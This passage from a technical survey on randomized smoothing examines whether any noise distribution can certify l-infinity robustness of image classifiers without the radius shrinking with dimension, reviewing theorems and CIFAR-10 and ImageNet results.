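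max over μ ≥ 0 of [ μ · p_A − D(μ) ]

Here D(μ) is the total amount by which μ times the original density exceeds the shifted density, for the worst allowed shift. At μ = 1 it equals the total variation distance. The bound gives the known tight radii for Gaussian and Laplace noise, so any improvement must come from the choice of noise.

Zhang and colleagues considered the Gaussian's thin shell a defect, because the noisy copies lie so far from the original picture. They multiplied the Gaussian density by ‖z‖^(−k), which moves the noise towards the centre. For l-infinity, they used the largest entry in this factor and kept the Euclidean length in the Gaussian part:

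density proportional to ‖z‖_∞^(−k) · exp( −‖z‖₂² / 2σ² )

This mixed noise favours directions towards the corners of the cube, where the strongest l-infinity attacks lie. The worst attack changes every value by the full budget r. No formula for the radius exists, so they estimated D(μ) by sampling. On CIFAR-10, using networks that others had trained with Gaussian noise, they obtained these certified accuracies:

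| l-infinity radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 58% | 42% | 31% | 25% | 18% | 13% |
| Mixed noise | 60% | 47% | 38% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

The mixed noise certifies about as many images at a radius of 8/255 as Gaussian noise does at 6/255, so it extends the radius by about a third for the same number of certified images. The gain is smaller at most other radii. Neither noise gave a useful result on ImageNet.

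In the published reviews of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, one reviewer argued that, given the known lower bounds, the new noise could improve on the Gaussian only by a constant factor. The same reviewer considered the baselines weak, since interval bound propagation already certified about 32% at 8/255 and another smoothed classifier about 63% at 2/255. Another reviewer wrote that it was unclear how the new noise scaled with dimension, and that l2 gains of about one percentage point might be within measurement precision. The reviewers kept their scores after the authors replied, and at least two supported the paper.

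A third reviewer pointed out that the l2 results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues reported gains of one to three points over the Gaussian, but Yang and colleagues found that extra density at the centre only reduced the radius at equal σ. The choice of noise level may explain the difference. In high dimensions, the factor ‖z‖₂^(−k) mostly moves the thin shell inwards, so the result resembles Gaussian noise with a smaller σ. The pretrained networks came in only a few noise levels, and adjusting k would have allowed levels in between. The same effect could explain part of the l-infinity gain, because the mixed noise also shrinks as k grows.

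### Automatic certificates for any noise

*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) replaces case-by-case derivations with a numerical search that accepts any continuous noise and any l_p norm. For a candidate direction of attack, the program samples the ratio of the shifted noise density to the original one. It then adjusts the attack's length until the attack is just large enough to change the worst-case prediction. A second search, particle swarm optimisation, varies the direction to find the smallest such attack. The procedure takes less than ten seconds per image.

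The calculated radii closely matched the known formulas for Gaussian and Laplace noise. They also showed that Yang and colleagues' formula for Pareto noise, which has very heavy tails, is not tight. Unlike a proven formula, this approach can give a radius that is too large if the search misses the most damaging direction.

Hong and colleagues used the program to compare Gaussian noise with Laplace, Cauchy, hyperbolic secant and generalised normal noise and with two mixtures, all at σ = 1. The l1 comparison also included Pareto noise, but none of the comparisons included uniform noise, the best known choice for l1. Gaussian noise gave the largest radius at most values of p_A in all three norms, including l-infinity.

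They nevertheless concluded that the Gaussian is not optimal for l2, because tuning the noise raised their overall score, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The two findings are compatible because the score also depends on how accurately the network classifies noisy pictures. One version of the tuning changes the noise only at certification, without retraining the network. Yang and colleagues had tested such mismatches on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and found that each network was most accurate under the noise it had been trained on.

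## Can independent noise of another shape do better?

Changing the shape of independent noise cannot remove the factor d^(1/p − 1/2). Kumar and colleagues proved this for noise drawn independently for each input coordinate from one symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. For p above 2, the largest l_p radius that can be certified with such noise is σ · d^(1/p − 1/2) times a constant that depends only on the class probabilities. The radius certified with Gaussian noise already scales this way with d, so another shape could improve only the constant.

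### A classifier that adds up the values

No certificate can reach a given radius if even one base classifier has the required p_A and a change of that size flips its smoothed prediction. Kumar and colleagues prove this limit with a classifier that uses only the sum of all values, much like the one that detected a brighter picture by averaging.

Let S be the sum of the d noise values. The classifier returns A if the noisy picture's sum exceeds the clean picture's sum by at most t, and B otherwise. The threshold t is set so that P(S ≤ t) = p_A. The attacker then adds ε to every value, which raises the sum by dε:

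probability of A after the attack = P(S ≤ t − dε)

The noise is symmetric about zero, so S is as likely to be positive as negative. When dε reaches t, the probability of A has therefore fallen to one half, and the certificate must end there. All d entries of this attack equal t/d, so its l_p norm is (t/d) · d^(1/p), and

R ≤ t · d^(1/p − 1)

The variances of independent values add up, so S has variance dσ². Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with finite variance, limits the probability that S lies further than t from zero to dσ²/t². By symmetry, half of this probability belongs to the upper side:

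1 − p_A = P(S > t) ≤ dσ² / (2t²)

This limits t to σ√d / √(2(1 − p_A)), and the radius to

R ≤ σ · d^(1/p − 1/2) / √(2(1 − p_A))

If the certificate also uses a separate runner-up probability p_B, the classifier has a second threshold and returns B beyond it. The factor 1/√(2(1 − p_A)) then becomes the average of itself and 1/√(2p_B).

The averaging that exposes a brightness change under Gaussian noise therefore works under any independent noise with finite variance.

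### How much room the bound leaves

At σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the l-infinity radii in intensity levels out of 255 are:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Certified with Gaussian noise | 2.7 | 0.38 |
| Limit for any independent symmetric noise | 8.1 | 1.2 |

Noise of another shape could therefore gain at most a factor of three here. This limit rises from 1.7 at p_A = 0.9 to 7 at p_A = 0.999, because Chebyshev's inequality becomes very loose for rare events.

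For ordinary noises, even this room disappears in high dimensions. Kumar and colleagues point out that, by the central limit theorem, the sum tends to a Gaussian as d grows, whatever the distribution of the individual values. With Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 picture, S exceeds 32 in 1% of copies. With Laplace noise of the same level, the corresponding threshold is only about 0.01% higher. The sum classifier alone thus prevents Laplace noise from certifying more than about 2.7 levels.

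Only noise with a very extreme shape for its dimension could come near the limit of 8.1. Suppose the noise leaves 49 of 50 copies of a CIFAR-10 picture almost unchanged, and in the fiftieth it raises or lowers a single value by 98. Its standard deviation is still 0.25 per value, and the sum classifier now withstands a change of about 8.1 levels. But another classifier could detect the attack directly from the values the noise leaves almost unchanged, so the true certified radius is close to zero.

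### Generalized Gaussian noise

Kumar and colleagues also derived a bound for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density in each coordinate is

density proportional to exp( −(|z|/b)^q )

With q = 1 this is Laplace noise, with q = 2 it is Gaussian, and as q grows it approaches uniform noise between −b and b. For q of at least 1, the tails are thin enough to use a Chernoff bound, which is much tighter than Chebyshev's inequality for very rare events. For any positive λ small enough to keep the averages finite,

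P(S > t) ≤ (average of e^(λS)) / e^(λt) = (average of e^(λz))^d / e^(λt)

The average splits into d equal factors because the noise values are independent. Bounding one factor and choosing λ well gives

R ≤ 2σ · d^(1/p − 1/2) · ( √ln(1/(1 − p_A)) + √ln(1/p_B) )

The theorem requires both probabilities to lie between e^(−d/4) and 1 − e^(−d/4). Some restriction is natural because, with Laplace noise, the average of e^(λz) is infinite once λ reaches √2/σ. On CIFAR-10, the condition excludes only probabilities within about 10^(−333) of 0 or 1, which is far closer than sampling could establish.

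Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives these radii, in multiples of σ · d^(1/p − 1/2):

| p_A | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified with Gaussian noise | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Chebyshev limit, any independent symmetric noise | 2.2 | 7.1 | 22 | 71 |
| Chernoff limit, generalized Gaussian noise | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 12.1 |

The Chernoff limit is lower than the Chebyshev limit only when p_A exceeds about 0.994. In the CIFAR-10 example, it is 9.9 levels, compared with 8.1 from Chebyshev. But it stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate, and the ratio between them falls towards 2√2, or about 2.8, as p_A approaches 1. So no noise in this family beats the Gaussian by more than a constant factor, however confident the classifier is.

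### Why the Gaussian loses least

For noise that is not Gaussian, adding up the logarithms of the density ratios, as the Neyman-Pearson test does, detects an attack better than adding up the values. For a small shift, each logarithm is roughly the shift times the slope of the log density at that noise value. The total is still a sum of many independent terms, so it is nearly normal.

How well the test works depends on the Fisher information, I, which is the average squared slope of the log density in one coordinate. If the density has no jumps, the l-infinity radius in high dimensions is approximately

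R ≈ Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(d · I)

For Gaussian noise, I equals 1/σ², which gives the usual radius. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, no other noise with the same variance has a smaller I. Laplace noise has I = 2/σ², so its radius is 1/√2, or 71%, of the Gaussian radius. This matches the figure from the differential method. In the CIFAR-10 example, the Laplace radius is 1.9 levels.

In *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*, Dong, Su and Zhang (2021) proved a more general version for database queries, where noise has to hide one person's record. Their theorem covers densities that fall exponentially with a power of an l_p norm, including many whose coordinates are not independent. They found that nearly all shifts are about as hard to detect as under Gaussian noise of a suitable level. The exceptions include a shift of one coordinate, where only that coordinate's noise matters,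 so the dimension has no effect. They also found that Gaussian noise needs the least variance for a given degree of protection. In their simulations, the Gaussian approximation was close by 30 dimensions.

Later results for l2 shifts are consistent with this. Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, studied spherical noise whose density falls as exp(−r^η), where r is the scaled distance from the centre. In high dimensions, the certified radius hardly changed with η. Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, proved that if the privacy requirement is strict enough, no additive noise with the same mean squared error gives better privacy than Gaussian noise in the limit of high dimension.

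### Uniform noise in a cube or a diamond

The density of uniform noise drops suddenly to zero at the edge, so the approximation above does not apply. For this case, Kumar and colleagues measure how much two shifted shapes overlap.

Suppose the noise is uniform in the cube that runs from −b to b in every coordinate, and the attacker adds ε to every value. In each coordinate, the original and the shifted range share a length of 2b − ε out of 2b. The two cubes therefore share the fraction

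(1 − ε/2b)^d

of their volume. At ε = 2b/d this is (1 − 1/d)^d, which is always below 1/e, or 37%. Now take a base classifier that returns A everywhere in the original cube and B everywhere outside it. It has p_A = 1, but after the attack A keeps less than 37% of the votes. Even unanimous votes on the clean picture cannot support a certificate of this size, so for every p_A

R ≤ 2b / d^(1 − 1/p)

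At σ = 0.25, b is 0.43, so the l-infinity radius is at most 0.07 intensity levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.0015 on ImageNet. At p_A = 0.99, the exact CIFAR-10 radius is about 0.05, less than a fiftieth of the radius that Gaussian noise certifies.

The sharp edge of the distribution explains the difference. An attack of size 2b/d moves an average of one value per noisy copy outside the range that noise around the clean picture can reach, and one such value is enough to distinguish the attacked picture from the clean one.

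The second theorem concerns noise that is uniform in the l1 ball of radius b, a high-dimensional diamond. Here the attacker changes only one value, by ε. A point with first value z₁ lies in both the original and the shifted ball if the larger of |z₁| and |z₁ − ε|, added to the absolute values of the other entries, is at most b. That larger number equals |z₁ − ε/2| + ε/2, so the overlap is again an l1 ball, centred halfway between the two and with radius b − ε/2. Volume varies with the d-th power of the radius, so the shared fraction is once more (1 − ε/2b)^d. A change to one value has the same size in every l_p norm, and

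R ≤ 2b / d, for every p

Kumar and colleagues say that both bounds depend even more badly on d than the bound for independent noise. For the cube, this holds at any fixed noise level, because σ is b/√3 in every dimension. For the l1 ball, it holds only if b stays fixed as d grows, and then the noise shrinks too, since σ is roughly √2 · b/d. At a fixed σ, the bound is about 1.4σ in any dimension, or 90 intensity levels in the CIFAR-10 example, which is too large to rule out any l-infinity radius of interest. Laplace noise has the same level sets and is a better guide to this shape. Its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

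### Does another shape raise the top-class probability?

All these bounds compare noises at the same σ and p_A, but a network might recognise images more easily under one noise than under another with the same σ. A network with p_A = 0.90 under Gaussian noise would need a p_A of about 0.965 under Laplace noise to certify the same l-infinity radius, and would certify a larger one if its p_A under Laplace noise reached 0.99.

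Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They retrained a ResNet-110 for each noise distribution and estimated p_A for 500 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. p_A depended on the variance of the noise but hardly on its shape, so changing the shape did not raise p_A enough to make up for the smaller radius.

An experiment that Hong and colleagues designed for another purpose supports the finding. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST for each of 14 values of the exponent q and calculated the l-infinity radii numerically. If p_A does not depend on the shape, their overall score for certified accuracy should change with q exactly as the radius does at a fixed p_A, and the Fisher information predicts that change. Relative to Gaussian noise, the results are:

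| Exponent q | 1 (Laplace) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 (Gaussian) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted radius | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Measured score | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The two rows differ by two percentage points at most. Hong and colleagues' best score was 0.0880, at q = 2.25, against 0.0879 for the Gaussian. They concluded that the Gaussian is not optimal for l-infinity, but with 1,000 test images and 1,000 noisy copies of each, the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

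p_A probably follows the variance because a network combines many pixels. For a linear classifier, the noise matters only through a weighted sum of its values. Unless a few weights dominate, that sum is nearly normal whatever the shape of the noise, and its spread depends only on σ and the weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of Classifiers to Uniform ℓp and Gaussian Noise*, analysed noise drawn uniformly from l_p balls, from the diamond (p = 1) to the cube (p = ∞). When the noise level is expressed as σ, the level that a linear classifier tolerates is, for every p, proportional up to constants to the input's Euclidean distance from the decision boundary. They extended this result to classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input, and their predictions were accurate for deep image networks.

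Uniform noise is an exception, since Yang and colleagues measured higher accuracy with it for convolutional networks. But this higher accuracy doesn't make uniform noise on a cube useful against l-infinity attacks, because the limit of 0.07 levels holds even when p_A is 1.

### Noises and certificates outside the theorem

The main theorem applies only to independent, symmetric noise. Without symmetry, S may not be positive half the time, and without independence, its variance may not be dσ². The theorem therefore does not cover Zhang et al.'s mixed noise, whose density depends on the largest entry, or any spherical noise other than the Gaussian. Blum et al. and Yang et al. derived limits for arbitrary noise using different arguments.

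The sum classifier also needs noise with finite variance. Cauchy noise has such heavy tails that the average of many draws varies as much as a single draw, so a larger picture doesn't help the sum classifier. A classifier that counts how many values have risen does better. Under Cauchy noise of scale γ, a small shift ε of every value raises the expected share of risen values by about ε/(πγ), while the standard deviation of that share is only about 1/(2√d). The certified l-infinity radius therefore still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

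The theorem also applies to a single fixed noise distribution. Hong and colleagues obtained larger gains by tuning the shape and scale of the noise separately for each picture, which raised the average l-infinity radius on ImageNet from 0.63 to 0.72 intensity levels. Because the limit is proportional to σ, it would also rise if larger pictures could still be classified with more noise added. Kumar and colleagues examined this possibility by varying the image resolution.

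The limit applies only to certificates computed from the probabilities of the top two classes. A certificate that also used other measurements of the actual network might rule out the classifier that adds up all the values, and the proof would then place no limit on the radius.

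## Can any noise distribution avoid the loss?

Letting the noise in one pixel depend on the noise in others does not avoid the loss, because two theorems from 2020 apply to any noise distribution. Blum and colleagues proved that noise that certifies a fixed l_p radius for every base classifier must grow with the dimension d when p exceeds 2. Yang and colleagues proved that the radius must shrink as d grows if the noise must leave small differences between inputs detectable. Both results give the same factor as the Gaussian certificate, d^(1/p − 1/2).

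### What dependent noise can hide

Noise that is dependent across pixels can help against a single known attack. Suppose the noise adds the same Gaussian random number, with standard deviation w, to every value of the picture. Brightening the whole picture by r shifts that number by r, so the certified radius against brightening is w · Φ⁻¹(p_A) in any number of dimensions. With w = 0.05 and p_A = 0.99, that is about 30 intensity levels out of 255.

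The same noise gives no protection against an attack that raises half the values and lowers the other half. The difference between the two halves contains no noise, so a base classifier can detect the attack with certainty. A second random number, added to one half and subtracted from the other, would hide this attack too, but not attacks that follow other patterns. If d is a power of two, there are d mutually perpendicular patterns of +1 and −1. Hiding each one requires a separate random number, which adds w² to the variance of every value.

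Covering all d patterns gives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = w√d in each value, and its l-infinity radius is the usual σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √d. Blum and colleagues used the same perpendicular patterns to show that no other arrangement can make the standard deviation grow more slowly than √d.

### From a guarantee to total variation

Their theorem uses the score gap, p_A − p_B, which is the top class's lead over the runner-up. If a noise distribution protects every input with a gap above m, for every base classifier, against all changes of l_p size up to r, then shifting the noise by any such change moves it a total variation distance of at most m.

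To see why, suppose an attack lowers the probability of some event S from 0.8 to 0.5, a difference of 0.3. Take a base classifier that returns A with probability 0.75 when the noisy copy falls in S, and with probability 0.25 otherwise. Before the attack, A has probability

0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.65

and the other class has 0.35, so the gap is 0.3. After the attack, both classes have probability 0.5 and the vote is tied. No guarantee for this noise can therefore cover every input with a gap of 0.3. The same construction works for any event whose probability changes by more than m. The base classifier here tosses coins, but if the noise has a density, a deterministic classifier can do the same by dividing each region into small pieces with different labels.

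Conversely, as with splitting noise, a gap of more than twice the total variation distance is always safe.

### The least spread in one dimension

If we cut the line into intervals of length r, an attack that shifts one-dimensional noise by r moves each interval exactly onto the next. The intervals' probabilities approach zero far out on the line, so the increases from one interval to the next, moving inwards to the most probable interval, add up to at least that interval's probability. The intervals where these increases occur form one event, and the shift changes its probability by exactly the sum of the increases. That sum can be at most m, so no interval of length r can have a probability above m.

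With m = 0.1, the noise therefore has to occupy at least ten intervals. Blum and colleagues combine this argument, which is strong for small gaps, with one from Chebyshev's inequality for large gaps, and obtain

average squared noise ≥ (r² / 200) · (1 − m) / m²

The constant 200 was not optimized. Uniform noise on a line segment of length r/m has a total variation distance of exactly m and a variance of r²/(12m²), so for small gaps the constant could be lowered to about 12 but no further.

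### Many long directions at once

Protecting against a longer attack in a given direction requires wider noise in that direction. The longest l-infinity attacks point towards the corners of the cube. Noise can be wide towards one corner and still narrow elsewhere, as the brightness example shows, so the proof needs many mutually perpendicular directions in which long attacks are possible.

A simple recipe produces them. From each pattern v, make two patterns of twice the length, (v, v) and (v, −v). Starting from the single number 1, two rounds give

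(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

If d is not a power of two, each pattern changes k values, where k is the largest power of two below d, and leaves the rest unchanged. This gives 2,048 patterns for CIFAR-10 and 131,072 for ImageNet. Because k is always more than half of d, a pattern scaled to an l_p norm of r has a Euclidean length of at least r · (d/2)^(1/2 − 1/p).

The noise must be wide along every one of these directions. Because they are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem allows the squared widths to be added:

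average squared length of the noise ≥ (r² · d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) · (1 − m) / m²

Dividing by d gives the average variance of one value, which has to grow as d^(1 − 2/p). At p = 2 this factor is 1 and the noise can stay the same in every dimension. For l-infinity, the noise level must satisfy

σ ≥ r√d · √(1 − m) / (28.3 · m)

For changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the theorem and the Gaussian certificate require these noise levels:

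| | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, minimum for any noise | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 14 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, minimum for any noise | 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 97 | 18 | 5.2 |

A gap of 0.98 corresponds to a p_A of 0.99 with two classes. The minimum noise level at that gap is so low that the theorem hardly restricts the choice of noise, although practical certificates at large radii depend on such confident votes. At a gap of 0.5, the ImageNet minimum of 0.61 is also below noise levels that researchers have already used. The theorem shows how fast the noise must grow with d, but it does not alone rule out a certificate for 8/255 on ImageNet.

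Much of the difference between the two rows comes from loose steps in the proof. For small gaps, the Gaussian needs about 23 times the minimum. A factor of 2 comes from the total variation step, another factor of 2 from counting only half the directions, and a factor of 5.6 from the one-dimensional bound. Using the actual 131,072 directions raises the ImageNet minimum from 0.61 to 1.1 at a gap of 0.5, and from 4.1 to 7.1 at a gap of 0.1. For independent noise, the bound from the classifier that adds up all values is 8.6 at a gap of 0.5.

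Some noise distributions must be scaled up much faster than √d. Blum and colleagues calculated the total variation distance for uniform noise in a cube. By their formula, keeping that distance at 0.5 for an 8/255 attack on ImageNet requires a σ of about 2,000. Gaussian noise needs a σ of 9.

### Nearly every pixel needs the noise

The theorem so far limits only the average, so a designer might hope to put most of the noise into a few unimportant pixels. A peeling argument rules this out. Remove the value with the most noise. An attacker can choose to leave that value alone, so the noise in the remaining d − 1 values must satisfy the same total variation condition by itself, and the theorem applies again in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step shows that the value with the i-th largest variance must satisfy

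variance ≥ (r² · (d − i + 1)^(1 − 2/p) / 800) · (1 − m) / m²

On ImageNet, at 8/255 and a gap of 0.1, at least half of the values need a σ of at least 2.9, 90% need at least 1.3, and 99% need at least 0.41. The bound for 99% of the values is a tenth of the bound for the average, but it also grows with √d.

### Does the noise have to be heavy-tailed?

For noise with independent, identically distributed values, Blum and colleagues draw a further conclusion: the distribution of each value must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are more common than under any exponentially falling density. The inequality behind this is

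P(|z| > t) ≥ ( c · r(1 − m) / (t · m) )^(2p/(p − 2)), for some t above c · r(1 − m)/m

where z is the noise in one value and c is a constant. For l-infinity the exponent is 2, so the right-hand side falls only as 1/t².

The inequality only has to hold for some t, and a Gaussian whose σ grows with the dimension satisfies it easily. At t = σ, the left-hand side is 0.32 in every dimension, while the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/d. An appendix to the same paper shows that a Gaussian with σ = 4.5 · (r/m) · d^(1/2 − 1/p) meets the total variation condition. Gaussians have thin tails, so the theorem does not require heavy tails in the usual sense.

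The claim makes more sense for a single distribution that stays the same as d grows. Its variance would have to be infinite, which is possible only with heavy tails. Heavy tails would still not be enough, because a classifier that combines enough independent noise values can distinguish any two different distributions. The scale of independent noise therefore has to grow with d, whatever the noise's shape.

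Any bound on variance also has a weakness when the noise is heavy-tailed. Cauchy noise has infinite variance in every dimension, so it satisfies the noise-size theorem automatically, even though its l-infinity radius still shrinks as d grows. A limit that covers such noise must be based on something other than its size.

### Robust nearby, distinct far away

Yang and colleagues measure what the noise leaves detectable. An extremely wide Gaussian makes every smoothed classifier nearly constant, which is perfectly robust and of no use. They therefore call smoothing useful only if it meets two conditions:

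- Robustness: if two inputs are less than r apart, and any base classifier gives a class probability of at least 1/2 + s at one of them, that class still has a probability of at least 1/2 at the other.
- Accuracy: if two inputs are at least 1 apart, some base classifier has a class probability that differs between them by at least ℓ.

The chosen norm measures both distances. The number s is the margin by which p_A exceeds one half, and ℓ is a minimum total variation distance between the noisy copies of two well-separated inputs. If this distance is close to zero, no classifier can reliably tell which of the two inputs a noisy copy came from.

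Yang and colleagues show that the growth function, the largest probability a region can reach after the attack, is concave in the region's original probability. Together with the robustness condition, this implies that the noisy copies of two inputs less than r apart are within a total variation distance of 2s. With a two-class gap of m = 2s, this is the same condition that Blum and colleagues derived with their coin-tossing classifier.

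Smoothing maps each input to a probability distribution, and the total variation distance between two distributions replaces the distance between their inputs. The map must keep the distributions of nearby inputs close together and those of distant inputs far apart. Mathematicians call such a map an embedding, and its distortion measures how unevenly it stretches distances. The question is whether a space with the l-infinity norm can be embedded with little distortion in the space of distributions.

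### Why a cube does not fit

The obstacle is a property called cotype 2. A normed space has it if some constant C satisfies the following inequality for every list of vectors x₁, …, x_n:

average of ‖±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x_n‖ ≥ (1/C) · √( ‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖² + … + ‖x_n‖² )

The average is over all choices of signs, and the smallest C that works is the cotype-2 constant. It limits how short a randomly signed sum of long vectors can be. In the space of distributions under total variation, the constant is no more than √2. (The first preprint of Yang and colleagues prints the inequality the other way round, which would not give the theorem.)

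The unit vectors are a quick test for the l-infinity norm. Each of them changes one value by 1 and leaves the rest alone, so each has length 1. Any signed sum of all d of them has entries of +1 and −1, and its l-infinity length is also 1. The inequality becomes

1 ≥ √d / C

so C is at least √d. For l_p with p above 2, the signed sum has length d^(1/p), and C is at least d^(1/2 − 1/p). No norm on d dimensions has a constant larger than order √d, which makes l-infinity as bad as any norm can be, up to a constant factor.

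A simplified version of the proof shows how this limits the radius. Pretend that the distributions are points in Euclidean space and that the map from inputs to points is linear. The accuracy condition then requires that changing one value by 1 moves the point by at least some length a. An l-infinity attack changes every value by +r or −r, so it moves the point by a signed sum of d vectors, each at least ra long. Averaged over all sign patterns, the squared length of this sum is at least d · r²a². At least one pattern therefore moves the point by ra√d or more. If robustness allows a movement of at most b, then

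r ≤ b / (a√d)

Each single-pixel change has to leave a trace, and the attacker can combine all d traces at no extra cost in the l-infinity norm.

Real noise distributions are not points in Euclidean space, but the square root of their total variation distance behaves like a Euclidean distance. Results by Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn then replace the map with a linear one, at some cost in precision. The final theorem is

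r ≤ K · (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C₂

where C₂ is the cotype-2 constant and K is a fixed number. For l_p norms this limits r to the order of d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2, and to a constant when p is 2 or less. No noise that meets the two conditions can therefore certify an l1 or l2 radius that keeps growing with the dimension.

Gaussian noise matches the theorem's dependence on d. When σ is much larger than 1, its l-infinity radius is approximately (s/ℓ) / √d. The theorem's upper bound has the fourth root of s/ℓ instead, so it is considerably larger than the Gaussian radius when margins are small, but the gap does not grow with d.

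### How mild is the accuracy condition?

The accuracy condition applies to every pair of inputs at distance 1. In the l-infinity norm, these include two pictures that are identical except for one value, which is black in one and white in the other, and no image classifier needs to tell those apart. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the condition as very mild, since the classifier that separates the two inputs can be completely arbitrary.

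The proof depends on these pairs because their differences are the unit vectors that make the cotype constant large. With the Gaussian noise that certifies 8/255 on ImageNet at a gap of 0.5 (σ = 18), turning one value from black to white changes the distribution of noisy copies by a total variation distance of only 0.02, so this noise fails the accuracy condition for any larger ℓ. But an entirely black picture and an entirely white one are a Euclidean distance of 388 apart, more than 21 standard deviations, and remain easy to tell apart. Photographs of different objects lie in between. The theorem does not settle whether a network can still recognise them, and finding out would take experiments with larger pictures and more noise.

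The theorem also applies only if s/ℓ is small enough, and the published proof requires it to be at most 1/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, s is at most about 0.006, which corresponds to a p_A of 0.506. As Yang and colleagues say, this confidence stays a fixed distance above one half as d grows, but the distance is tiny. Of the two theorems, only the noise-size theorem applies directly to a p_A of 0.99, where it gives the very low minimum in the table above.

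### Noise size or usefulness

Yang and colleagues criticise noise-size bounds as indirect evidence, because proving that the noise must be large does not prove that a classifier will fail under it. Gaussian l2 smoothing, for example, succeeds with noise whose total length far exceeds the certified radius. Their own theorem requires the noise to preserve information, so it describes a conflict between robustness and usefulness.

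Blum and colleagues reply that the other theorem leaves unclear how the limit depends on anything besides dimension. Theirs shows that, for nearly every pixel, smoothing fails at radii above the order of

σ · d^(1/p − 1/2) · m / √(1 − m)

The last factor is 0.11 at a gap of 0.1, 0.71 at a gap of 0.5 and 6.9 at a gap of 0.98. A confident classifier may therefore have a much larger radius than a less confident one at the same noise level.

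The criticism applies to the inference in Blum and colleagues' abstract that the required noise will eventually dominate the useful information in an image. This inference compares the noise in one pixel with that pixel's range, but a network combines many pixels. The cotype theorem avoids the inference only by requiring that single-pixel differences survive the noise. Neither result proves that real photographs become unrecognisable.

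| | Kumar and colleagues | Blum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise covered | independent, symmetric, finite variance | any fixed distribution | any distribution, even one that varies with the input |
| Quantity limited | radius at a given σ | σ at a given radius | radius, if differences of size 1 stay detectable |
| Confidence covered | any p_A below 1 | any gap below 1 | p_A just above one half |

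### Two related results

An earlier theorem also sets a minimum size for the noise, but under a stricter definition of robustness. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) requires a family of Rényi divergences between the noise and its shifted copy to stay below a limit κ. It proves that, for l-infinity attacks, the largest entry of the noise must then average at least the order of r√d / √κ. Gaussian noise exceeds this minimum by a factor of order √(log d), which is about 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet. Noise whose density falls exponentially with its largest entry exceeds it by a factor of order √d.

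Their experiments show the same ranking. With Gaussian noise, they certified roughly half of the CIFAR-10 images at an l-infinity radius of 1.5 intensity levels and roughly half of the ImageNet images at 0.28. With the exponential noise, the corresponding radii were 0.04 and 0.002.

Yang and colleagues object that this definition of robustness is non-standard and that the bound implies nothing for the original problem. For example, shifting uniform noise moves some of its probability to places where the unshifted noise never lands, which makes the Rényi divergence between the two infinite. Uniform noise therefore never meets the definition, although it gives valid certificates and is the best choice known against l1 attacks. The definition is stricter than certification requires, so the minimum noise size it implies does not apply to certification.

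Hayes found a similar decline for generalized Gaussian noise whose exponent matches the attacker's norm. He computed the certificate with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. For l4, this divergence contains a term that depends on the attack's Euclidean length, which can be d^(1/4) times its l4 length. The certified l4 radius therefore shrinks as d^(−1/4), the same rate as for Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.99, his formula gives a radius of 0.21σ, while the ordinary Gaussian certificate, converted to l4, gives 0.31σ. His result covers only one noise family and one method of certification, so a better noise or a tighter divergence could in principle have avoided the decline. The two general theorems rule this out as far as the dependence on d is concerned.

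### What a way around would have to change

Both general theorems allow any base classifier, including ones that nobody would train, such as the coin-tossing classifier in the total variation argument and the single-pixel detectors in the accuracy condition. Both theorems also assume that the certificate uses only class probabilities under the smoothing noise. Yang and colleagues say that using more information about the network is one way around their theorem.

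The third assumption is that every input receives the same noise. Smoothing normally works this way, and Cohen and colleagues specify that σ does not change with the input. The noise-size theorem and the bound for independent noise both depend on this assumption. Yang and colleagues also relied on it in their first preprint, where they suggested input-dependent noise as a way to avoid the loss. They gave random pixel deletion as an example of smoothing that does more than add fixed noise. In the final version, they extend their theorem to noise that varies arbitrarily from input to input and drop the suggestion.

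Changing the noise distribution therefore doesn't help if both conditions must hold for all inputs. But the theorem counts every list of d numbers as an input, and almost none of those lists look like photographs. It leaves open whether a scheme could meet weaker conditions on realistic pictures alone. The theorems also assume the attacker can change the input in all d dimensions. Blum and colleagues suggest, but leave to future work, reducing the dimension before smoothing, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

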